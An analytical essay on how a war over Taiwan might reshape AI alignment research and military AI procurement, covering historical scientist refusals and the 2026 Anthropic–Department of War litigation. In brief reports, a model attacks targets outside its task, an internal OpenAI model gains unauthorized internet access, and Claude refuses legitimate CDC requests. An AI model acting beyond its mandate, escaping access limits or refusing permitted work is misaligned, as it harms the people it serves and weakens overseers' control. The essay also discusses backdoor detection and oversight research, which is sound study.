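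The strategy does not reject safety entirely. It covers the military's own use of AI and does not cancel any research programme. It orders criteria for "robust experimentation" and calls for reports from users within days. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the strategy does not mention AI ethics, but also does not explicitly withdraw the department's long-standing preference for meaningful human control of weapons. The law firm Holland & Knight, advising contractors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, expects the department to keep demanding strict cybersecurity. The strategy also tells officials to write "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, which led to disputes with companies.

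Hegseth wrote all this in peacetime, so it is probably a fair guide to what officials would say at the start of a war over Taiwan. It is less useful for predicting what they would do after several months of fighting, when some of the systems had failed.

### Why commanders might want alignment research

Officers have strong reasons to want AI systems that follow orders. A system that misunderstands its instructions can hit friendly troops or civilians, and the officer is held responsible. A system that acts without being asked can widen a war. In UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked. If a military agent did the same to the computers of a neutral country's port, that country could quickly become an enemy of the United States.

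Simmons-Edler, Lushenko (of the US Army War College) and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. They point out that modern AI is brittle, meaning that its performance can drop sharply when conditions differ from those in its training, even in ways a person would hardly notice. A targeting system trained on vehicles in forests might misidentify vehicles in a desert. One trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe might do worse in East Asia, where a war over Taiwan would take place. Engineers cannot easily find such faults by inspecting the model, because they do not fully understand how it reaches its decisions.

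On this view, a military that wanted weapons that worked would have to fund research on reliability and on methods of understanding what a model is doing. The study of pilot errors supports this argument. Crashes were expensive, so the Army Air Forces began funding a new science. Military demand could even correct a weakness of civilian AI research, which has seldom had to deal with a determined enemy.

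The history also shows limits to what commanders' self-interest can achieve. The Army Air Forces got a rubber wheel on a lever during the war, but the larger research programme came at the end, when psychologists were available and had time. Military users in a short war over Taiwan might likewise find quick ways around a model's faults, for example by limiting it to tasks it does well. That would make the system safer, but nobody would learn why it failed.

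Alignment researchers also study more than obedience. A model that does whatever its operator says is aligned with the operator, but it offers no protection against the operator's unlawful orders. The armed services can be reluctant to pay for protection against their own members, as the history of locks on nuclear weapons shows. And an officer who has seen a system obey a thousand orders will usually believe it is under control, while a researcher who studies deception would ask whether it would still obey when it had something to gain by refusing.

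### Which alignment work would find a sponsor

The table applies the rule to five kinds of alignment research and shows who would have a reason to pay for each. It doesn't consider whether they would have the staff and compute to do the work.

| Subfield | What researchers want to know | Who would have reason to pay in a war | Military interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to attack | Can an enemy fool the system or take it over? | The armed services, intelligence agencies, defence contractors | Strong |
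| Reliability | Does the system still work in unfamiliar conditions? | The armed services, defence contractors | Strong, mostly for systems already in use |
| Interpretability | What happens inside the model when it makes a decision? | Intelligence agencies, accident investigators, frontier developers, donors | Moderate |
| Detection of deception | Is the model hiding its aims or actions from its operators? | Intelligence agencies, frontier developers, donors | Strong for enemy sabotage, weak otherwise |
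| Oversight of systems more capable than their overseers | How can people check work that they cannot fully judge? | Frontier developers, donors, perhaps military planners | Weak at first |

Robustness is the safest topic for a researcher who wants steady wartime funding, because the enemy would keep finding new attacks. But much of the work would be secret, and a defence designed for one radar or drone might be of little use elsewhere. Reliability research would also receive money, though the January strategy relies on rapid use in the field to expose faults. Field trials are good at finding common failures but poor at finding rare ones, so researchers who study rare failures would have to explain why a commander should wait for their results.

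It is harder to predict whether military sponsors would support interpretability research. If a targeting system kills the wrong people, commanders and lawyers will want to know why. The military has funded such work before, through DARPA's Explainable AI program. But that program aimed at explanations that would help users decide whether to trust an answer, and a model can give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached the answer. Many alignment researchers want to know what the model is computing, which takes longer to find out and may not help a commander during the war.

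Military interest in detecting deception by AI models would depend largely on the source of the deception. The United States would fear that Chinese agents had planted backdoors in its models, and would want to know whether captured or copied Chinese models contained any, so research on backdoors would do well. A model that had learned to deceive its operators without an enemy's help would interest the military much less, at least until it caused an incident that could be traced to it. Researchers studying such models could describe their work as counter-espionage, much as AI researchers after the Mansfield Amendment described theirs as command and control. Some of the methods would be the same, but a detector that works on planted triggers may miss a model that learned to conceal its aims on its own.

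Research on overseeing AI systems more capable than their overseers is the hardest safety research to justify in a wartime budget, because the worst dangers it addresses seem likely to come after the war. But officers might need it sooner than they expect. The strategy's Agent Network project is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and a staff officer may have only minutes to check an agent's plan based on more information than any person could read. The armed services would have a practical reason to fund research on checking such plans if they began to fail in battle. If they succeeded, officers would probably check them less and less, leaving the research dependent on donors and the frontier developers.

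## What scientists and companies achieved by refusing

Scientists who objected to a military project could leave it, petition the government, campaign in public or refuse funding. Americans and their wartime allies tried all of these between 1944 and 1986. Staff at one AI company objected to a military project in 2018, as did the management of another in 2026.

### Objections to the atomic bomb, 1944 to 1945

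Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he feared a German bomb. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one, and he asked to go home. Security officers confronted him with a file of allegations that he planned to spy for the Soviet Union. He showed that much of it was false. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and he sailed on Christmas Eve. He turned to medical physics and later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

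Historians usually name Rotblat as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. His departure did not slow the work, and because he kept his promise to stay silent, it could not encourage anyone else to leave. Most of the story comes from his own account, which he published in 1985.

By the spring of 1945, scientists at Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory had largely finished their work on reactors and had time to think about how the government would use the bomb. James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate who ran the chemistry division, chaired a committee of seven that included Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg. Their report of 11 June argued that secrecy could not preserve the United States' lead for more than a few years. The committee warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust other countries would need to agree on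 controls. It proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

Franck took the report to Washington the next day with Arthur Compton. They could not see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, so they left it with an aide. Compton added a note pointing out that the report did not mention the lives a quick end to the war would save. On 1 June, Stimson's advisers on the bomb had already recommended using it on Japan without warning. They asked four physicists, Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer, whether a demonstration could work instead. The four replied that they could think of none likely to end the war, and the advisers kept their recommendation.

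Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman. The final version, dated 17 July and with 70 signatures from the Chicago laboratory, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, and General Groves held it until 1 August before passing it to Stimson's office. Truman was abroad and almost certainly did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer discouraged Edward Teller from circulating the petition.

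The signatories did not speak for all their colleagues. On 12 July the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, had polled 150 of its scientists. Fifteen percent wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would end the war fastest with the fewest American losses. Another 46 percent chose a "military demonstration" in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender before full use. The remaining 39 percent preferred a demonstration elsewhere or no use at all. Officials could count the largest group as supporters of the bombing, although some of its members may have meant a much less deadly demonstration.

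The protesters at Chicago had little leverage because they had already delivered what the project needed from them. The scientists whose work was still essential were at Los Alamos, where the petition did not circulate. Secrecy also kept the protesters from appealing to Congress or the newspapers, so they could object only through Groves and other officials who disagreed with them.

### The campaign for civilian control

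The same scientists had much more success a few months later. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have let serving officers run a powerful atomic energy commission and imposed long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. The House Military Affairs Committee held a single day of hearings on it and reopened them briefly only after scientists complained.

Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence at first supported the bill, but many younger scientists did not. Groups from Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and New York formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. Its members moved to Washington, explained nuclear physics to senators and reporters, and found an ally in Brien McMahon, a senator from Connecticut who introduced a rival bill in December. Truman dropped his support for the first bill and signed McMahon's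 on 1 August 1946.

The new Atomic Energy Commission, which had five civilian members, took over the bomb laboratories and plants from the Army in January 1947. Scientists had changed who was in charge, but they had much less effect on the research, because the commission's main business for years was making bombs and the materials for them. The act that created the commission also gave the armed services a formal committee to represent them and included the strict secrecy rules that the scientists had feared from the Army.

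Public opinion helped the physicists after Hiroshima. Americans wanted to hear from them, and they could now speak about much of what they knew. They also had a bill that Congress could vote for, whereas in the summer of 1945 they had been asking a wartime president to set aside his advisers' plan.

### The pledge against missile defence money

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to build defences against Soviet nuclear missiles, partly in space. Many physicists thought it could not work and that trying would speed up the arms race. In 1985 scientists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois, among them Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright, John Kogut and Michael Weissman, wrote a pledge not to seek or accept money from the programme. By the spring of 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed it, including more than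 half the professors in the country's twenty leading physics departments.

The government kept the programme going. Officials at its university research office said they had many more proposals than they could pay for, and most of the money was going to defence companies and the government's own weapons laboratories. Nobody knows how many of the signatories would otherwise have applied, since scientists in unrelated fields such as cosmology could sign without giving up any work.

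The pledge may have mattered more as a public statement of expert opinion. Congress repeatedly gave the programme less than Reagan requested. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society, which included scientists from weapons laboratories, concluded that it would take a decade or more of research just to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons could defend against missiles. Budget deficits and concern for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences also restrained Congress, so it is unclear how much the pledge contributed.

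David Parnas, a computer scientist who had advised the Navy for years and had no general objection to military work, resigned in June 1985 from a panel on the programme's battle-management software. He argued that nobody could make the software trustworthy, because engineers could not know in advance what targets and countermeasures it would face or test it under realistic conditions. Other panel members replied that a looser, less centralised design could make the software manageable. The government continued without Parnas, but his question about how to trust software that had never been used in a real battle is close to the one Anthropic raised in 2026.

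### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, used machine learning to find people and vehicles in drone video. Google supplied software and expertise under a small subcontract, worth at least $9 million, which managers hoped would lead to much more. When employees learned of it, several thousand signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying the company should stay out of "the business of war". About a dozen resigned.

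Google answered that the software only marked images for people to review and was not for offensive use. The employees replied that better surveillance would help the military choose whom to kill. On 1 June 2018 managers told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out building weapons, as well as surveillance systems that violated international norms, but allowed other work with the military. In October the company dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

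The Pentagon moved the work to other companies. Palantir became the main supplier of Maven's software, and in 2024 the Army awarded it a contract worth up to $480 million for the system. The protest probably delayed military image recognition only briefly, if at all.

Google's own position lasted less than seven years. In 2022 it won a share of a new Pentagon cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the promises on weapons and surveillance from its principles, saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together. That July it received one of the four military AI awards. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that his department was installing Google's Gemini models on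 classified networks, according to MeriTalk.

The staff who won promises in 2018 had no contract or law to enforce them. They relied on managers' fear of losing scarce engineers, and that fear weakened as competitors took military work and the company cut jobs. Some employees now object as individuals. In March 2026 a group of Google and OpenAI employees filed a court brief in their personal capacities to support Anthropic, a competitor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

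### How Anthropic and the Department of War fell out

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of the 2026 dispute and sets out the facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War had its own version, Claude Gov, with a looser usage policy than the commercial one. The policy permitted uses such as analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

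In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use might still be an abuse. He also argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could be very serious. He said that abandoning the limits would betray the company's founding purpose, and he offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

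The department's main reason was that the law and elected officials, not a supplier, should decide what the military may do. Michael also feared that a commander might have to wait for a company's permission. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. He was also troubled by a report that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro that January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop it.

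Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

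The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for departments that relied on them. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The next day Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. They did not reach an agreement, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in California and Washington.

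### Two rulings on the same events

The California case concerned a 2010 law that lets the secretary exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system. The government first argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it. The government did not answer this evidence and largely gave up the argument. Its remaining claim was that it could no longer trust a company that had attacked it in the press.

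On 27 August Lin struck down the designation and the wider bans. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. The government was also still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's most capable model for finding security flaws. Lin accepted that the department could buy AI from whomever it liked.

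The Washington case concerned a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018. The law covers technology that "any person", not only an adversary, might manipulate so that it fails to work as intended. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is deliberately changing how it works, which legally counts as manipulation even if the motive is good. He wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". MeriTalk reports that, because the company could enforce its contract terms through training, the majority thought the department could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. The majority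 called this a "deeply sobering prospect", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The majority relied partly on a 2025 case in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had given the episode little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could change Claude Gov after installation, but the court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

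But the reliability argument does not depend on the health agency's experience. With a written limit, a commander knows what the supplier forbids and can argue about it before the battle. Training gives a model a general tendency to refuse, and nobody can list in advance every request that will trigger it. A model trained to avoid killing without human approval might hesitate over an air-defence order that its developer would have allowed.

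Two facts weaken this argument as applied to Anthropic. The department and its cloud providers test each Claude model before they approve it for operations, so they have some chance to find unwanted refusals. Every large language model is also unpredictable, and Lin thought Claude no riskier in this respect than other models of its kind. The judges in Washington took the same unpredictability as support for the government. At the May hearing, Katsas said that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

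Both sides were making claims about reliability. Anthropic feared that a model might kill when it should not, and the department feared that a model might not fire when ordered. The officers who resisted locks on nuclear weapons shared the department's fear.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product was not that kind of threat. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security.

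The rulings are compatible as interpretations of two different laws, but the judges also disagreed about why the department acted. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the majority saw a supplier losing business because it refused a contract term. The standard of review may explain part of the difference. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved doubts about the law's meaning in the government's favour.

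### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Its supporters include the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). On 18 November the government asked the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance.

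The court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects it to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are little evidence for a forecast, and the full court could still uphold the designation after a rehearing.

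The exclusion still stands, although the department had not posted the formal order needed to apply it broadly when Steptoe wrote in October. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, puts the government's case more moderately than Hegseth did. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty for the military when it keeps control over lawful uses.

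Michael repeated on television on 20 November that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company forbids using its software for weapons development and managing battles. This appears to conflict with RedState's report that Anthropic had allowed Claude to be used for weapons development. Michael may have been describing the company's general terms rather than its terms for the military.

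### What the other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Hegseth's January strategy included an "any lawful use" clause, so a developer that wanted new military work had to accept that term or negotiate around it.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the ban on Anthropic. According to OpenAI, the contract allowed all lawful purposes, but the company kept limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons and would enforce them partly through technical safeguards it controlled. Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted lawful use without such limits a few days earlier.

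If OpenAI's description is right, the department accepted a kind of safeguard from one company that it had treated as a danger from another. The department would probably answer that OpenAI had signed the clause, so the two sides agreed on who would settle a dispute over the limits. OpenAI could also have conceded more than it claimed, since a safeguard against unlawful surveillance does not stop surveillance that the law permits. Amodei had a commercial reason to belittle a competitor's deal, and outsiders have not seen the full contract.

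By June, according to Michael, the department had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to other suppliers.

### Refusing in peace and in war

Largely the same scientists failed in July 1945 and succeeded in 1946, and their opinions had changed little. Peace let them speak openly and gave Congress time to consider an alternative. It also removed the most powerful argument against them, that soldiers would die because of delay. Compton had made that argument about Franck's report, and Hegseth and Trump made it about Anthropic.

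The 2026 dispute also took place during a war, as the United States was fighting Iran. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The judges weighed a limited financial loss for one company against interference in how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reported. Lin still ruled for Anthropic in March and again in August, so the war made the courts more cautious but did not decide the outcome. A larger war, with American ships being sunk, would probably make judges more cautious still.

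Anthropic's refusal in 2026 also did not stop the military from using Claude in operations against Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker, which cites CNBC. The company had already delivered its models, and Trump had threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the changeover.

Refusal in peacetime has a different weakness, which is that people lose interest. Google dropped its 2018 promises in 2025, without a crisis comparable to a war, when the managers who had made them decided that military work was acceptable.

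Anthropic survived its refusal, at least commercially. It says the designation lost it billions of dollars in business, but it sold shares to the public in November, and they closed 17 percent above the offer price on their first day. A company with a large civilian market can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, though less easily if a war shrank that market.

### Does refusal change the research?

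Refusal has mostly changed who does the work. Rotblat's colleagues finished the atomic bomb after he left the Manhattan Project, and weapons laboratories did the missile defence research that university physicists declined. Palantir replaced Google, while OpenAI and Google are replacing Anthropic.

The exceptions involve people whom the sponsor could not easily replace. Government agencies kept working with Anthropic on Mythos while the ban was in force. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use Mythos, and Michael described it as a separate matter because it could find and repair security flaws. Having something scarce gave Anthropic influence that a petition would not have. It also gave the government a reason to compel the company, and Hegseth considered using the Defense Production Act because Claude was so useful.

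Experts have also changed research by persuading funders that a project would not work, as the American Physical Society's panel did for laser weapons. To do this, they had to understand the subject and be free to publish, and some had to have worked on the programme. An alignment researcher who refuses all contact with military AI avoids contributing to its uses but may know too little about its failures to convince Congress of them.

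Replacing suppliers also affects which safety work the military gets. If the developers most worried about unreliable weapons leave or are pushed out, the remaining companies will give officers fewer warnings. But a developer that stays has less freedom to train its own limits into a model. After the September ruling, a company risks a designation like Anthropic's if, without the department's agreement, it trains its model to refuse certain military tasks.

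Developers may respond by training separate military models that refuse less. Anthropic has already adapted Claude Gov for national security users, so the technique is familiar. It would be safer for both developers and the military to agree before installation on exactly which requests a model should refuse, and to test that it refuses those and no others, which would itself be alignment research.

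## What a war over Taiwan would change in AI research

Anthropic and the Department of War disputed contract terms while the United States was at war with Iran, which makes no AI chips. A war over Taiwan would threaten most of the world's supply of those chips and set the two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, against each other. The war's effects on research would depend on how it began and how long it lasted.

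### The risk of war and its likely length

American officials used to warn that China wanted to be able to take Taiwan by 2027, but they have since played this down. US intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that an attack would be extremely challenging and carry a high risk of failure, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美企防务主管：AI竞争或增强北京攻台动机*. Around the start of 2026, users of the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at about 37 percent, but this is a weak guide because they bet play money on an event that might be years away.

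AI gives China an extra motive to attack Taiwan, although its political claim to the island matters more. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that Taiwan's chip factories used to protect the island because China needed them too. American export controls have since cut China off from the best chips, so it would lose less if the factories stopped. America will depend less on those factories as TSMC builds plants in Arizona, which gives Beijing a reason to act early. Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman who runs Palantir's defence business, gave a similar warning in October 2026, though his company profits when the Pentagon worries about China.

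Xi Jinping also has reasons to wait, including a fragile economy and doubts about whether his armed forces are ready. He and Trump met three times in 2026. Their last meeting, in Shenzhen in November, was warm but produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Miller writes in *The chip war’s next battleground* that Xi and Trump did not extend the trade truce that expires in January.

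The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, reported in 2023 on 24 wargames of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the landing in most of them, but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft within three or four weeks. In 2025, CSIS reported on 26 wargames of a Chinese blockade. Even limited blockades tended to cause casualties and put pressure on both sides to escalate.

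The war games did not cover AI research. Those that simulated an invasion stopped after the first weeks, so they can't show whether two nuclear powers with large industries would then make peace or keep fighting, which would matter greatly to AI researchers.

### Four kinds of conflict

The table gives rough estimates of when each mechanism would start, based on the historical cases and on current American law.

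| Conflict | Contracts | Recruitment | Secrecy | Priority ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade without US combat | Weeks, as orders under existing agreements | Very little | Weeks, through export and access rules | One to three months, as chip stocks run down |
| Short US-China war | Days, as orders under existing agreements | Weeks, mostly staff on loan from their employers | Days | Days for weapons, weeks for chips |
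| Long US-China war | Three to six months for large new programmes | Six to eighteen months | Up to a year for a new law | Weeks, followed by allocation of compute |
| Rearmament afterwards | One to two years, then lasting for decades | Gradual, through jobs and graduate funding | Partly permanent | Fading as supply recovers |

A blockade would affect AI mainly through chips. Chip plants need steady power, and Taiwan generates nearly half of its electricity from liquefied natural gas. It stores only about eleven days' supply of the gas. Servers already abroad would keep deliveries going for some weeks, but computing prices would rise at once because buyers would expect a shortage. The higher prices would first affect alignment groups that rent their computing, while researchers inside the frontier developers would probably keep most of their access. Few people would change jobs, though a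 capabilities team whose next training run was delayed might have time to help colleagues in alignment.

In a short war the military would use the models it already had, as it did in the Gulf War of 1991 and against Iran. It would ask developers for engineers to fix problems, and some of the most useful would be people who test how models fail. Alignment research would lose a few weeks of their attention. The damage could last longer if outside researchers lost access to the models, because officials would have little reason to restore it quickly.

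The government has already acted quickly to limit access to an AI model. In 2026 it ordered a temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, after learning of a possible way around the model's safeguards, according to The Cairo Review. Nobody had settled which agency had the authority to do this. Cloud providers, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have improvised, and in a war they would have less time to resolve disagreements.

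Alignment researchers could also gain from a short war. Thousands of officers would have used AI agents under pressure, against an enemy trying to deceive them, and the record of failures would be better evidence than laboratory tests. The Department of War would decide whether researchers outside the government saw it.

A long war would involve all four mechanisms. CSIS estimated in 2023 that the United States would use up its long-range anti-ship missiles in less than a week, so after a month or two the government would be trying to rebuild its stocks. It would want AI to run factories, guide drones, break into Chinese networks and plan supplies. If chips stopped arriving, as in the worked example of frozen supply, the government could get more computing only by taking it from other users.

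Alignment researchers would lose computing power, foreign colleagues and students within the first year. The table of alignment subfields suggests that military sponsors would fund work on attacks, backdoors and reliability. Work on overseeing systems more capable than people would depend on AI developers and on donors, who would probably have less to give.

Rearmament after the war might last longer than any of these changes, as military funding of physics did after 1945. A government that had nearly lost a war for lack of chips would build chip factories and pay universities to train AI researchers. Some of that money might go to basic research, and alignment could then have a large and steady public funder in the United States for the first time. But many good jobs in the field would require a security clearance.

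### What the wars in Ukraine and Iran changed

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 redirected many engineers in Ukraine to military work. In 2023 the government set up Brave1, a programme that gives grants to weapons developers and connects them with soldiers. Ukrainian companies trained vision models to steer a drone over the last few hundred metres, after jamming has cut the pilot's signal. By the end of 2024 one Ukrainian system had collected about two million hours of drone video, and in January 2026 the defence minister said that allies could train models on the country's combat data. The engineers' work is close to what the Rad Lab's physicists did, though the models are small enough to run on cheap chips.

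The war in Ukraine drove researchers out of Russia. The government exempted many computing specialists from its call-up of September 2022, much as OSRD obtained draft deferments for its contractors' staff. But the digital ministry estimated that about 100,000 computing specialists, a tenth of the country's total, had left that year. Academic ties broke even faster. The day after the invasion, MIT ended its partnership with Skoltech, a technology university near Moscow that it had helped to found.

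Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed American AI companies much less. Microsoft and Amazon hosted data for the Ukrainian government, and Palantir supplied software for choosing targets, but these were existing products. OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months after the invasion, and the race that followed absorbed far more researchers than the war did. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November. Rivalry with China probably explains these decisions better than the war in Ukraine does. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had promised large grants, hurt funding for alignment research more than anything else in 2022.

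The war in Ukraine also disrupted the supply of neon, which chipmakers use in the lasers that print circuits. Ukraine produced about half of the world's purified neon, and its two main producers stopped work in March 2022. Chipmakers used their stocks and found other suppliers, and chip output hardly suffered. But TSMC's factories would be much harder to replace than neon.

Although the Department of War changed suppliers during the 2026 campaign against Iran, there is little sign that any developer reorganised its research. OpenAI did pause the training of most of its capable models in September, but Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that it did so because an internal model had gained unauthorised access to the internet.

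This evidence suggests that a war barely affects AI research in a country that is not short of people, money or chips. Ukraine was short of soldiers and shells, so its engineers moved into war work. The United States had no shortage that its AI researchers could fill. A blockade of Taiwan would differ mainly because of the chips, and a war in which American ships were sinking would differ in every respect. The cases of Ukraine and Iran therefore set a lower limit on the effects to expect.

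### Sixteen months in 1940 and in 2026

OSRD and its predecessor took about sixteen months, until October 1941, to involve most of the country's leading physicists. Nuclear physics and radio engineering changed little in that time, so a physicist's training stayed useful.

AI changes faster. One common measure is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months. Over sixteen months that gives:

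2^(16 ÷ 4) = 2^4 = 16

If a model could do four-hour tasks at the start of a war, a later one could do 64-hour tasks, about a week and a half of a person's work. This estimate depends heavily on the doubling time. At seven months, which METR measured for 2019 to 2025, task length would grow only about fivefold.

If the faster trend held and a government took as long to assemble alignment researchers as OSRD took to assemble physicists, the researchers would end up studying obsolete models. Their advice on deploying AI agents would also come after the period when it mattered most. This is another reason to expect officials to rely on existing contracts and control of compute, which they can use within weeks.

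Losing chips could slow the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, attributes about half of past AI progress to more compute and half to better algorithms. By that estimate, if compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, task length would double every eight months instead of every four, and so grow fourfold in sixteen months. The actual increase could be smaller, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and the agents that now do part of their work run on the same chips. It could be larger if developers moved chips from paying customers to research.

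Forecasts of how long the chip industry would take to recover from the loss of TSMC range from about 20 months to about 15 years. The shorter forecasts depend on the new plants in Arizona, which still need Taiwan for some production steps.

### How China would mobilize its AI companies

China has spent more than a decade preparing to use civilian technology in war. Xi made "military-civil fusion" a national strategy in 2015, and two years later he set up and chaired a commission to run it. The policy encourages the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to buy from private companies and universities, and defence firms to share what they know with civilian ones. A 2010 law on national defence mobilization also lets the state requisition civilian property and assign war work to companies. Chinese officials would therefore not need a debate like the one in Congress over the Defense Production Act.

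Chinese officials would still have reasons not to take over the laboratories. The Cairo Review describes Chinese policy as steering companies without seizing them. Officials can already influence a developer through party channels, cybersecurity reviews, model registration, partnerships with state-owned firms and the allocation of computing. China's best AI companies also rely on young engineers, open-source software and commercial customers. A company that answered mainly to a ministry might lose its best researchers and fall behind, even if it had first claim on state computing. Officials seem to understand this, since their plans emphasise pay, mobility and support for private firms.

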